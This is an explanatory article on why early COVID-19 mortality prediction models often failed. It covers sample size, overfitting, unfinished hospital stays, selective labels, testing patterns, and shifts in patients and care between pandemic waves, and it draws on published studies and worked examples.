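Even four predictors may be too many. The formula aims for an average slope of 0.9 across all the datasets a team might have collected, but a team has only one. In an example in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025), 300 patients were enough to reach that average, but the slopes of individual models varied very widely. The paper instead proposes a sample large enough to give a model an 80% chance of an acceptable slope. This makes little difference for models with 10 to 30 predictors but requires substantially larger samples for models with fewer than ten. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations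 for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, also note that formulas of this type can underestimate the number of patients needed.

Even a single hospital with few deaths could have considered fewer predictors. The *BMJ* published the 2020 guide on 18 March, with free software for the sample size calculation. COVID-19 researchers were not unusual in overlooking this step. A later review was titled *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*.

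### Flexible models and penalties

Random forests and neural networks usually need more events than regression. The 2020 guide cites simulations in which machine-learning methods needed more than ten times as many events per predictor, and some were still unstable with over 200 per predictor. At that rate, 71 deaths would not be enough for even one predictor. Flexible methods need so many events because they examine combinations of measurements and cut-off points as well as the measurements themselves. In Miller and Blume's simulations (*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, 2026), a logistic regression on five predictors had six parameters, while a neural network on the same predictors had 33,841.

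The danger is smaller than the number of weights suggests, though. When Miller and Blume trained these models on 500 simulated patients, every type had an accuracy between 72% and 74%. Their network, like most modern ones, was trained with a penalty on large weights, which limited its flexibility. The test also favored regression, because the simulated outcomes came from a logistic formula. Their results and those of the Chicago random forest, which did about as well as the better regressions, suggest that flexible models do not always do worse on average when data are scarce. But they have less chance to do better, because there are too few deaths for them to learn the complex patterns that a regression cannot.

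Penalties and shrinkage can correct some overfitting in regressions too. The 2019 paper by Riley and colleagues describes a model that predicted death within a year among 394 patients with diabetes who were starting dialysis. With 84 deaths, the dataset was about the size of a typical COVID-19 one. The model's developers used bootstrapping to estimate a shrinkage factor of 0.903 and multiplied every weight by it, which reduced the weight for smoking from 0.631 to 0.570. They then reset the intercept so that the average predicted risk still matched the death rate.

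Like recalibration, this corrects the predicted risks but does not change how patients are ranked. It also cannot restore a useful predictor that the team discarded. The lasso, a penalty that sets some weights to exactly zero, can change the ranking and selects predictors automatically. But in small datasets, it may select quite different predictors if a few patients are replaced by others.

The team also has to estimate the right amount of shrinkage from the same few deaths. If a model looks excellent by luck, the team tends to estimate too little shrinkage, so the correction is weakest when overfitting is worst. The 2019 paper quotes the statistician Hans van Houwelingen, who warned that shrinkage "works on the average but may fail in the particular unique problem".

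### One patient, many possible risks

A model's average score may not show how much its prediction for one patient depends on which patients happened to be in its training data. Suppose that many hospitals each trained the same ten-parameter regression on 397 of their own patients, all from the same population. By the usual large-sample approximation, 95% of these models would predict a risk between 15% and 51% for a patient whose true risk of death was 30%. The range would be 19% to 44% with four parameters and the same number of patients, and 22% to 39% with ten parameters and 2,000 patients.

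If doctors moved patients to a closely monitored bed once their predicted risk reached one in three, about 37% of the ten-parameter models would lead them to move this patient. Two models picked at random would lead to different decisions nearly half the time. The decision would depend on which other patients had happened to come to the hospital.

A single hospital can estimate this effect by retraining the model on bootstrap samples of its data and recording every patient's predicted risk each time. Miller and Blume propose two measures of how much these predictions vary. One is the width of the range that holds the middle 95% of a patient's predicted risks. The other, the decision flip rate, is the share of pairs of models that disagree about whether a patient is above the threshold.

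They trained each type of model 100 times, on samples of 500 or 5,000 patients, and applied it to 10,000 others. Besides the simulated patients, they used records from GUSTO-I, a large heart attack study, to predict death within 30 days. The networks and the regressions had similar average scores, but patients' predicted risks varied much more from one network to the next. Some of this variation came from randomness in training. Refitting a standard regression to the same data gives the same answer every time, but a network starts from random weights. Changing only these weights and the order of the patients in training moved individual risks about as much as using a completely new training sample.

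Averaging the predictions of many models, as random forests do, makes them steadier, but doctors can no longer read the model as one equation. As a compromise, *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes a penalty that trains a single model to stay close to its bootstrapped versions. But all the bootstrap samples reuse the same 71 deaths, so if those patients were unusual, the steadier model will still give the wrong risks.

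Unstable predictions matter less for planning how many beds a hospital needs than for deciding which patient gets one, because errors for individual patients partly cancel out in the total. A model with unstable predictions can still have a positive net benefit across a whole hospital.

### Small tests that hide failure

Most teams that tested finished models had even fewer events to work with. In the BMJ review, the median external validation of a model for COVID-19 patients had 299 patients and 42 events. The standard error formula in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.83 for a model that scores a C statistic of 0.75 in a test of this size. The lower end would mean a weak model, while the upper end is the median C statistic that developers of COVID-19 mortality models reported,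 so the test could not clearly show that an average model had got worse.

The test is no better at detecting inaccurate risk estimates. Even if the model predicts exactly 42 deaths and 42 patients die, the interval around the observed-to-expected ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.32. When a team compares ten models on 42 deaths, the best score may be due to chance. Halving the width of the interval around the C statistic would take about 1,200 patients and 170 deaths. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warn that many external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers, and recommend calculating the required sample size for each model and setting instead of using a rule of thumb.

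### The cost of waiting

With patients dying every day, a rough model in April 2020 might have been more useful than a good one in July, provided it improved on what doctors would do without it. The models in the London test did not consistently predict better than even age or oxygen saturation. An overfitted model also gives extreme risks, so its errors are largest for the patients whose predictions look most certain.

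Hospitals had quicker options than waiting for a thousand patients. They could build a smaller model, or recalibrate an existing score that already ranked patients well. A hospital that changes only the intercept needs just enough data to estimate its local death rate. At a death rate of 18%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes 226 patients, and to within ten points takes only 57, about ten of whom would have died. Adjusting the slope as well adds one parameter. Wynants and colleagues also favour updating existing models, because it takes less data than building a new one and usually gives more robust predictions.

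The other option was to pool data. Five hospitals with 397 patients each would together have had nearly 2,000 patients and about 355 deaths. Wynants and colleagues complain that researchers instead produced hundreds of similar models with little coordination. But the delays in the Netherlands suggest that hospitals could not have arranged pooling during a first wave. To pool data by April, they would have needed an agreement in place before the outbreak.

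### When a first model becomes worth fitting

A learning curve shows how a model's performance changes as its training data grow. The formula for S gives a learning curve when only the number of training patients varies. The table shows the average calibration slope to expect in new patients for different numbers of training patients, with a death rate of 18% and a Nagelkerke R² of 0.15.

| Patients | Deaths | Slope with 4 parameters | Slope with 10 parameters | Slope with 20 parameters |
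|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 36 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 397 | 71 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 179 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 2,000 | 358 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Adding patients helps most when the dataset is small. For a model with ten parameters, going from 100 patients to 397 raises the expected slope by 0.29, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by only 0.04. On these assumptions, a four-parameter model becomes worth fitting at about 370 patients and 67 deaths, and a ten-parameter model at about 930 patients and 167 deaths. The Dutch intensive care units, with their higher death rate, would have needed about 84 patients per parameter. The 607 patients they had admitted by the first peak would in principle have been enough for a model with seven parameters.

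Real outbreak data also show rapid early gains in precision. Hohl and colleagues recalculated the odds ratio for each symptom every week as the Munich dataset grew, starting in week 12 of 2020. They did this partly to explain why early COVID-19 papers had contradicted each other. Most of the confidence intervals narrowed quickly in the first few weeks. Loss of smell or taste, which became one of the best-known signs of the disease, gave usable results only from week 15, because the centre's form had not included it before then.

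Vianna, Gonçalves and Souza (2024), in *Analysis of learning curves in predictive modeling using exponential curve fitting*, drew learning curves for forecasts of new COVID-19 cases in the Brazilian states. They began with 14 days of data, forecast the next 14 days, then added one day and repeated the process for a year. The errors fell and then levelled off, but how quickly they fell and the level they reached differed between states. Because the study forecast case counts rather than individual patients' risks, its results can't be used to work out how many patients a hospital needs to train a model. They suggest, though, that one hospital's learning curve may be a poor guide to another's.

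A hospital could draw its own learning curve as patients arrive. Legha, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development*, propose repeating the sample size calculation as data accumulate and tracking the stability of individual predictions as well as average performance. The hospital could then publish its first model when the curves begin to flatten. Predicting when that will happen by extending the curves beyond the data is riskier, and Shamsutdinova and colleagues report that such extrapolations vary in accuracy. Their software uses simulated patients instead, but for a new disease nobody yet knows what realistic ones should look like.

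All of these calculations assume that each patient's outcome is known, but in the first weeks of the pandemic many patients in the datasets were still in hospital.

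## Unfinished hospital stays and selected patients

Censoring occurs when a dataset closes before a patient's outcome is known. It affected the sickest COVID-19 patients most, because they could spend weeks on a ventilator before they died or recovered. Pooling records does not solve the problem, because if ten hospitals close their datasets on the same day in April, about the same share of their patients will still be in hospital as at a single hospital.

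### The 88% death rate on New York ventilators

In April 2020, doctors at Northwell Health, the largest health system in New York, described 5,700 patients admitted to its 12 hospitals between 1 March and 4 April. News reports such as Bloomberg Law's *Almost 9 in 10 Covid-19 Patients on Ventilators Died in Study* (2020) gave the death rate for ventilated patients as 88%, and CNN reported that nearly all of them had died.

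Of the 1,151 patients the hospitals had put on ventilators, 282 had died by 4 April, 38 had left hospital alive and 831 were still there. The 88% death rate is 282 out of the 320 patients whose stays had ended. In a commentary on the coverage, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston pointed out that the right denominator is everyone who received the treatment. Dividing by all 1,151 gives 24.5%.

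The first figure is right only if the 831 patients still in hospital go on to die at the same rate as the 320 whose stays had ended, and the second only if none of the 831 dies. If all of them died, the rate would be 96.7%, so the final rate could fall anywhere between 24.5% and 96.7%. The paper warned that its rates gave too much weight to patients who died early and would probably fall. Some patients die within days of going on a ventilator, while survivors often need weeks to recover, so most of the first stays to end are deaths.

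Longer follow-up gave much lower death rates. *First prospective study of critically ill COVID-19 patients in NYC* (Medical Xpress, 2020) describes 257 critically ill patients at two New York hospitals, whom researchers followed for at least 28 days. Of these patients, 203 needed a ventilator and 101 died. Even if all 101 had been on ventilators, the death rate among ventilated patients would have been about 50%, although some patients still in hospital could have died later.

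In a larger study of 2,215 intensive care patients, 784 had died by day 28, 824 had gone home and 607 were still in hospital. The death rate was 49% among finished stays and 35% among all patients. By the end of follow-up, 875 had died and 137 remained in hospital, so the final rate was between 39.5% and 45.7%. Counting only finished stays had therefore overestimated the death rate, and counting all patients had underestimated it.

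Leaving out unfinished stays did little to distort the death rate for hospital patients as a whole. Of the 2,634 Northwell patients whose stays had ended by 4 April, 21% had died. *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability over time* (van Klaveren, Zanos and colleagues, 2022) later reported that 21.0% of the 12,163 patients admitted to Northwell hospitals between March and August died within 28 days. In the April data, patients who died had stayed a median of 4.8 days and those who went home 3.9 days, so the omission did not favour either group much. The close match is also partly luck, because the later figure counts moves to a hospice as deaths and includes patients who arrived after the April peak.

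### Using stays that have not ended

Time-to-event analysis can use unfinished stays without guessing how they will end. Suppose that of every 100 patients who enter intensive care, 20 die in their first week, 10 in their second and 10 in their third, while 10, 20 and 30 leave alive in those weeks. The true death rate is 40%. A group of hospitals admits 100 such patients at the start of each of three weeks and closes its dataset at the end of the third. By then 90 patients have died, 100 have left alive and 110 are still in intensive care. The death rate is too high among finished stays, at 47%, and too low among all patients, at 30%.

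The analysis instead takes each week of a stay separately and uses only the patients whom staff observed during that week.

| Week of stay | Patients observed | Died | Left alive | Chance of still being there at the start | Chance of dying in this week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 60 | 30 | 100% | 100% × 60/300 = 20% |
| 2 | 140 | 20 | 40 | 70% | 70% × 20/140 = 10% |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 40% | 40% × 10/40 = 10% |

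The last column adds up to 40%, which is the correct answer. In a real study, the third row would be the least certain because it includes only 40 patients.

Leaving intensive care alive is a competing risk, an event that removes a patient from the risk of dying there. The Kaplan-Meier method, the usual way to estimate a survival curve, does not account for competing risks. If researchers record discharged patients as censored, the method assumes that those patients would have died at the same rate as those still in intensive care. It multiplies the weekly survival rates of 80%, 86% and 75%, which gives a death rate of 49%. This estimate is slightly worse than the one from counting only the finished stays.

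The weekly calculation assumes that patients still in hospital will fare as earlier patients did at the same stage. This assumption fails if treatment changes or the latest arrivals are sicker. The method also cannot estimate what happens in weeks that no patient has yet reached. On 4 April, the Northwell patients still in hospital had been there for a median of 4.5 days, so even a perfect analysis could have given only a rough idea of how many ventilated patients would eventually die.

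Waiting a few weeks for more patients to die or be discharged solved much of the problem. In spring 2020, researchers studied 1,840 people with COVID-19 at hospitals run by Kaiser Permanente, a US health system. They adjusted for unfinished stays and published only once they knew most of the patients' outcomes. Other groups published sooner, and by May 2020 the reported death rates for ventilated patients ranged from 16% to 97%.

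Teams building prediction models also had to choose how to handle unfinished stays. Of the 41 papers that Galanter and colleagues considered for their Chicago test, 25 used logistic regression, which needs a yes or no outcome for every patient. A team can meet this requirement by predicting death within 28 days and training only on patients admitted at least 28 days before the data end, but this discards the most recent patients. Another 12 papers used Cox regression, which estimates how much each measurement raises or lowers the daily rate of death. Cox regression can include unfinished stays, but it overstates the risk of death, as Kaplan-Meier does, if the team treats discharge as censoring. The team can avoid this by also modelling the rate of discharge. A simpler fix is to assume that everyone who went home was alive on day 28, which is reasonable if few patients die after leaving.

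Excluding unfinished hospital stays harms a prediction model more than it harms an estimate of the death rate. Too many deaths in the training data raise every predicted risk, but recalibration can correct that later. The excluded patients, however, are mostly those who were ill for a long time and whose outcomes were hardest to predict. The model therefore learns weights that separate patients who died quickly from those who recovered quickly, and recalibration cannot correct those weights. Separating these two groups is easier than predicting outcomes for all patients on a ward, so the model's C statistic will also be too high.

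### When the outcome is a doctor's decision

Some models predicted admission to intensive care instead of death. Admission is quick to observe, but it depends on both how ill patients are and whom doctors choose to admit. Van Klaveren's team tested a Dutch model called COPE, which uses emergency department measurements to predict death and admission to intensive care. In the two Dutch hospitals with full records, 9.9% of first-wave patients under 70 went to intensive care, compared with 6.4% of those aged 70 and over, even though age was the best single predictor of death in the London test. The chance of admission fell with age after 70 because hospitals had a policy of not admitting older patients to intensive care.

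A model trained on patients of all ages in these records would learn that being 80 lowers a patient's "need" for intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would then repeat the old policy as though it were a medical finding. The researchers therefore tested predictions of admission only on patients under 70. That removes the clearest effect of the policy, but doctors may also have turned away very frail younger patients, and the model would still learn from those decisions.

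Similarly, in the Northwell data, 81% of the patients aged 18 to 65 who died had been in intensive care, compared with 43% of those over 65. Some of the older patients may have refused a ventilator, and others may have died too quickly to reach one. A model that defined severe illness as intensive care admission would have classified more than half of the older patients who died as mild cases.

Such labels also mean different things at different hospitals. Van Klaveren's team used admission to intensive care as the outcome in the Netherlands but going on a ventilator in New York, so their New York test compared COPE's predictions of admission with observed rates of ventilation. The predictions were off by 9.7 percentage points on average, mostly too high, possibly because not everyone in intensive care needs a ventilator.

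In other cases, an outcome is known only for the patients whom doctors selected, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. The Manchester model of CPAP failure has this problem because nobody knows whether the mask would have failed for a patient who never wore one. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) study how to estimate a finished model's error when labels are selective and the model is also being moved to a hospital with different patients.

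Suppose a hospital has 100 patients under 70 and 100 older ones, and doctors give the mask to 80 of the younger group and 20 of the older group. A model that predicts whether the mask will fail is wrong for 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. Among the 100 patients who wore a mask, its error rate is 14%, because most of them are young. Across all 200 it would be 20%. Ulichney and Coston's starting point is to give each patient with a known outcome a weight:

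weight = (share of such patients in the new hospital / share in the old one) × 1 / (chance that such a patient has a known outcome)

If the new hospital has the same mix of ages, each older patient counts five times and each younger one 1.25 times, and the estimate rises to the correct 20%. If three quarters of the new hospital's patients are 70 or over, the weights become 7.5 and 0.625 and the estimate rises to 25%. The full method also predicts the model's error from patients' measurements and uses that prediction to correct the weighted estimate. In experiments on eICU, a database of intensive care records from many US hospitals, its estimates were closer to the true error than those from methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

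The method would have struggled with COVID-19 triage. It needs every kind of patient to have some chance of a known outcome, and if a hospital never admits anyone over 80, there are no patients of that age to give extra weight. It also assumes that doctors chose patients using only recorded measurements, and that patients with the same measurements have the same outcomes in both hospitals. In 2020, doctors could see frailty that the record did not show, and treatment varied between hospitals and from month to month.

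### What the choice of tests tells a model

Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, so having a result is itself a sign of illness. Van Klaveren's team saw signs of this in blood tests from New York. In the first wave, 41% of patients had no result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), the marker of tissue damage, and the median among the rest was 431 units per litre. In the second wave, only 9% had no result and the median was 354. Some of that fall may be because second-wave patients were less ill. But D-dimer, the clotting marker, also differed between countries as would be expected from selective testing. Dutch hospitals measured it in 36% of first-wave patients and found a median of 1,100, while New York hospitals measured it in 64% and found 477.

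If doctors test only the sickest patients, a model trained on those patients links a high test result to the risk in that group. The same result may indicate a different risk in a hospital that tests everyone. Filling in missing results from the recorded ones can cause a similar error if the untested patients were healthier in ways the record does not show.

Testing habits can also change within one hospital in a few months. In Chicago, the share of patients without an LDH result rose from 16.5% among the first 309 to 27.5% among the next 207. For procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection, it rose from 17% to 33%. Galanter and colleagues suggest that doctors ordered such tests less as they grew more confident in judging patients without them. But missing D-dimer results fell from 41% to 27.5%, perhaps because doctors had become more worried about blood clots.

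Intensive care monitoring data also contain information in how often each patient is measured, because staff measure some patients more often than others. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) examined how much this information helps prediction, separately from the measurements themselves. Its models were trained on 7,762 patients at one institution and used data from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital. The simplest version used mainly the latest value of each measurement. A second added trends and variability, such as whether blood pressure was falling, and a third added the timing and frequency of measurements. The table shows their C statistics on later patients at the same institution and on patients at 204 other hospitals.

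| Information used | Same institution, 21,682 patients | Other hospitals, 43,878 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trends | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in the measurements helped both at the same institution and elsewhere. The timing and frequency of measurements helped a little at the same institution and not at all elsewhere, and they made the predicted risks slightly worse when Pike gave each hospital equal weight. A falling blood pressure means much the same thing everywhere, but six blood tests in a day may reflect concern about the patient in one unit and routine practice in another.

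The model that used timing and frequency was also more sensitive to gaps in the record. Deleting the last 12 hours of measurements harmed its predictions over four times as much as those of the model that used trends alone. When Pike deleted measurements at random throughout the record, the advantage of timing and frequency disappeared and returned only after retraining on records with the same gaps. The patients were from intensive care in general, not a COVID-19 group, but an overcrowded unit in 2020 could easily have had similar gaps in its records.

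The result was better when models were trained on many hospitals. These models gained from timing and frequency even in hospitals they had not seen, and when Pike applied them to the single institution. They still gained when the training set was cut to 7,762 patients, which suggests that the variety of hospitals mattered more than the number of patients.

### Three blood tests from Wuhan

One early model had several of these faults. *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used blood samples from 485 patients in the Wuhan region, 375 of them for training. A machine-learning method selected three measurements: LDH, C-reactive protein (CRP) and the share of lymphocytes among white blood cells. The team reported that these could predict death more than ten days ahead with over 90% accuracy.

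The model is a single decision tree that a doctor can follow by hand. *COVID19 Model of Yan for Mortality*, a transcription of the preprint by the software company Trisotech, gives the steps. If LDH is 365 or more, the risk of death is 98%. If LDH is lower and CRP is under 41.2, the risk is 0%. Otherwise, the risk is 25% if lymphocytes make up more than 14.7% of white cells and 85% if they do not. The tree does not use age.

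Most patients had given several blood samples, and the team trained the decision tree on the last complete one before death or discharge. By then, many of the patients who would die were already in organ failure, which raises LDH, while the survivors were nearly well enough to go home. Telling these groups apart is much easier than predicting the outcome on the day of admission, when many future survivors are also very ill. Ten times as many final samples would have made the rule more stable but would not have solved this problem.

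The team also tested the tree on earlier samples from its 110 test patients, and the claim of ten days' warning comes from this kind of check. But only 13 of those patients died. Another group checked the stability of the results by retraining the tree 1,000 times on different random parts of the training data. Depending on the run, the tree identified 8 to 13 of the 13 patients who died, and 52% to 81% of the patients it predicted would die actually died. On samples taken one day before the outcome, some versions missed a third of the deaths. The group also noted that 45% of the training patients had died but only 12% of the test patients, so the tree predicted death too often.

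This Wuhan model, which did little better than guessing in the London test, had a C statistic of 0.69 in Chicago, against 0.99 in its original paper. Galanter and colleagues trace the drop to the tree's first step, an LDH cut-off of 365, because average LDH was 274 in the Wuhan data but 386 among their own patients. A few extreme values can distort an average, but other figures from the same hospital support the explanation. A quarter of the Chicago patients with a result had an LDH above 417, so more than a quarter exceeded the cut-off, while only 59 of all 516 patients died. Even if all 59 had exceeded it, at least four in ten of the patients the tree put at 98% risk would have lived. The three regressions that ranked patients well in Chicago also used LDH, but they combined it with age and other measurements instead of relying on one cut-off.

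Doctors in the Netherlands and France also tested the tree and reported their results in letters to the journal that had published it. *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19* (Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues, 2022) compared the tree with age alone on the Dutch and French patients and on the Wuhan data.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | C statistic of the tree | C statistic of age alone |
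|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 344 | 154 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Dutch hospital | 305 | 61 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| French intensive care | 116 | 42 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Even on the Wuhan patients, the tree predicted only slightly better than age, and the difference was small enough to be chance. On the Dutch patients it was clearly worse than age. The difference in the French patients could also be chance, because the group was small, but their blood results show why the tree's tests helped so little in intensive care. The French survivors had a median LDH of 389, so the tree's first step, which uses LDH, predicted death for more than half of them. CRP and lymphocytes, which the tree uses for everyone else, were about the same in the French patients who died and those who survived.

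## Changing patients, treatments and death rates

A model trained on plenty of deaths and complete records can still give wrong risks a few months later if the patients or their care have changed. This is called distribution shift, and it usually builds up slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model that predicts sepsis, organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Researchers trained it on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had on the earlier patients. In 2020, hospitals went through larger changes within months.

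### Three kinds of shift

Call a patient's measurements X and the outcome Y, for example death within 28 days. Three things can change:

- P(X), the mix of patients. A hospital may start to admit younger people, or people with less severe disease.
- P(Y), how common the outcome is.
- P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome for a patient with given measurements. A 70-year-old with an oxygen saturation of 88% may be less likely to die in October than in March because doctors have learned how to treat the disease.

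A prediction model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of death given a patient's characteristics. The overall death rate, P(Y), is the average of the patients' individual risks, so it can change only if the mix of patients, P(X), or the risk for a given kind of patient, P(Y|X), also changes. Statisticians therefore use "label shift" only for the special case in which the death rate changes but the patients who die still resemble those who died before, and the survivors still resemble earlier survivors.

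The table shows an invented hospital with 100 patients and a model that uses only age. The model learned a risk of 10% for patients under 70 and 30% for older patients, and these risks are the same in every row.

| Situation | Patients under 70 | Patients 70 and over | Deaths predicted | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50, true risk 10% | 50, true risk 30% | 20 | 20 |
| More young patients | 80, true risk 10% | 20, true risk 30% | 14 | 14 |
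| Label shift, with deaths half as common | 53, true risk 5% | 47, true risk 16% | 19 | 10 |
| New drug that helps only older patients | 50, true risk 10% | 50, true risk 10% | 20 | 10 |

The model remains accurate for the younger patients because its predicted risk for each age group is still correct. In practice, this holds only if the model includes every patient characteristic that affects the outcome. If the new patients are also less frail and nobody recorded frailty, the change in patients will look like a change in P(Y|X).

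In the last two rows, the model predicts about twice as many deaths as occur. After the label shift, a single correction fixes the predicted risks for both age groups, because the odds of dying have fallen by the same factor for everyone. After the new drug, no single correction works because age no longer predicts death, so the model needs new weights.

A hospital can see a change in its mix of patients, P(X), on the day they arrive, but it has to wait for outcomes to detect the other two kinds of change. Even then, the death rate alone does not show which kind has occurred.

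### Shift or overfitting

Overfitting and shift both make a model do worse on new patients. Cross-validation and bootstrapping can detect overfitting because it affects predictions for any patients the model has not seen, even those who came to the same ward in the same month. Detecting shift requires testing the model on patients from another place or a later time.

*Development and validation of a dynamic 48-hour in-hospital mortality risk stratification* (Wiegand, Cowan and colleagues, 2022) describes a Cambridge model trained on 473 first-wave patients to predict death within the next 48 hours. Its C statistic was 0.90 on those patients, 0.87 in cross-validation within the first wave, and 0.86 on 1,119 second-wave patients. Most of the drop from 0.90 to 0.86 therefore occurred because the first score was inflated by testing the model on its own training patients, and changes between the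 waves could explain little of it. Both tests were needed to show this, because without cross-validation the whole drop could have been attributed to the changing pandemic.

The calibration slope is harder to interpret. *Predicting Need for Escalation of Care or Death* (Crooks, West and colleagues, 2022) describes a Nottingham model that used daily observations and blood tests to predict which patients would die or need intensive care the next day. The team trained it on 491 first-wave patients whom doctors considered suitable for intensive care, 90 of whom died or went there. Its C statistic was 0.91 in both waves, but in the second wave it overestimated risk and its calibration slope was 0.68. The team attributed this to changes in patients and care, including steroids. But bootstrapping on the first-wave data had already given a shrinkage factor of about 0.70, so overfitting alone could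 have produced a slope close to 0.68.

The team also trained a model for patients whom doctors had judged too frail for intensive care. More than 300 of them had died, so overfitting should have been much milder, yet the model's calibration slope in the second wave was 0.69. Some real change between the waves therefore seems likely in this group. The 30-day death rate among all the hospital's COVID-19 patients had fallen from 25% to 20%.

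More patients reduce overfitting, but they do not help against shift if they all come from the same period.

### Sorting the changes of 2020

The table sorts the main changes in COVID-19 care by their likely effects. It leaves out the death rate because every change could affect it.

| Change | Effect on the mix of patients | Effect on risk for the same measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Steroids | Some ward patients may no longer need intensive care | Lower for patients on oxygen or a ventilator |
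| Proning (turning patients onto their front to help their lungs) | Little | Probably lower |
| Later intubation | More patients in intensive care without a breathing tube | Changes what "not on a ventilator" implies |
| Crowding | Units may admit only some of those who need a bed | Possibly higher, with fewer staff per patient |
| Triage rules | Older or frailer patients disappear from intensive care data | Little for death, large if the outcome is admission |
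| New variants and vaccines | Different ages and degrees of illness | Could rise with a variant and fall with a vaccine |

*ICU strain and outcome in COVID-19 patients* (Demoule, Fartoukh and colleagues, 2022) compared 640 patients admitted to five French intensive care units from February to June 2020 with 526 admitted from July to December. The share who received steroids rose from 31% to 95%. The share who needed a breathing tube fell from 69% to 46%, while the share who received high-flow oxygen through the nose rose from 39% to 68%.

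Later intubation is hard to classify because it changed both the mix of patients and what a measurement meant. In the spring, a patient in one of these units without a breathing tube was usually among the less ill. By the autumn, many severely ill patients also had no tube, so a model that had learned to associate having no tube with lower risk would have underestimated their risk.

Severity scores may have changed in a similar way. Second-wave patients had worse oxygen levels than first-wave patients but a slightly lower median SOFA score (3 instead of 4). SOFA gives points for drugs that raise blood pressure, which patients sedated on a ventilator often need, so the lower scores may partly reflect fewer intubations rather than milder illness.

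Crowding can also change both who is in a unit's data and their risk, because a full unit may turn patients away and give less attention to those it admits. Demoule and colleagues measured crowding, which they called strain, as the difference between a unit's COVID-19 admissions each month and its monthly average, divided by the standard deviation. For each increase of one standard deviation, the odds of death within 28 days were 1.20 times as high, after adjustment for age, weight, chronic illness and SOFA score.

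The median strain was about two standard deviations higher in the first wave than in the second. The association may not be causal, but if it were, a difference that large would raise a 26% risk of death to about 34%. The association with death at any point in the hospital stay was weaker, with an odds ratio of 1.12 (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.28). One possible reason is that crowding brought some deaths forward without adding many. The bedside measurements in a typical COVID-19 model don't include how full the unit is.

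### Two waves in New York and the Netherlands

The clearest test of shift is the study by van Klaveren and colleagues. The NOCOS model was developed on 12,163 patients at 12 Northwell hospitals in and around New York, and the COPE model on 5,831 patients at four Dutch hospitals. All of them arrived between March and August 2020. The team tested both models on patients who arrived between September and December, 2,137 in New York and 3,252 in the Netherlands. The development data included 2,551 deaths for NOCOS and 629 for COPE, so overfitting should not have been much of a problem for either model.

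Between the two waves, deaths within 28 days fell from 21.0% to 10.1% in New York, but only from 10.8% to 10.0% in the Netherlands. New York's patients looked similar in both waves on the measurements that had predicted best in London, with a median age of 65 in the first wave and 66 in the second, and a median oxygen saturation of 97% in both. Some blood test results were better in the second wave, but by then doctors were also testing more of the less ill patients. Most of the fall in New York therefore looks like a change in P(Y|X), meaning that similar patients had become less likely to die.

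Records from five Massachusetts hospitals also suggest that the cause was specific to COVID-19. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (*Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, 2023) found that the death rate among patients with sepsis from COVID-19 fell from 33.4% in early 2020 to 14.9% in late 2022. The death rate from presumed bacterial sepsis in the same hospitals stayed at about 14.5%. A general improvement in hospital care or a change in record-keeping would probably have affected both groups.

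The table gives the results for predicting death in the second wave. The average gap is the mean difference, in percentage points, between a patient's predicted risk and the observed death rate at that predicted risk.

| Model and test patients | C statistic | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPE, Netherlands | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| COPE, New York | 0.78 | −0.33 | 0.82 | 2.9 |
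| NOCOS, New York | 0.77 | −0.50 | 1.33 | 5.1 |
| NOCOS, Netherlands | 0.81 | −0.39 | 1.55 | 4.0 |

Both models ranked patients by risk reasonably well in both countries, but NOCOS predicted too many deaths, even in the hospitals where it was developed. Its calibration slope was above 1, whereas overfitting produces a slope below 1. The researchers think they shrank the model's weights too much, which made its predicted risks too close together.

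COPE stayed accurate in the Netherlands because its developers had allowed for what van Klaveren and colleagues call the "March effect". Patients who arrived in March 2020 died more often than similar patients who came later in the first wave. Both COPE models included the date of admission as a predictor, and the researchers fixed it at the end of the first wave when predicting for new patients. The models could then use the March patients to learn how age and blood test results relate to risk without assuming that March death rates would last.

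The team checked how much this mattered by removing the date. Trained only on the March patients, COPE predicted that 17.1% of the second-wave Dutch patients would die, but 10.0% did. Trained on the whole first wave, it predicted 12.3%, and including the date reduced the overestimate to half a percentage point. The same steps barely helped in New York, where NOCOS's prediction was about seven percentage points too high with either the March data or the whole first wave, and still five points too high with the date included.

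Van Klaveren and colleagues suggest that early pandemic conditions lasted longer in New York, where hospitals were under more pressure. The timing of admissions may also have mattered. Northwell had admitted 5,700 patients by 4 April, so close to half of the training data probably came from the first five weeks. A date term can only extend a trend already visible in the data, and most of New York's improvement may have come too late for that.

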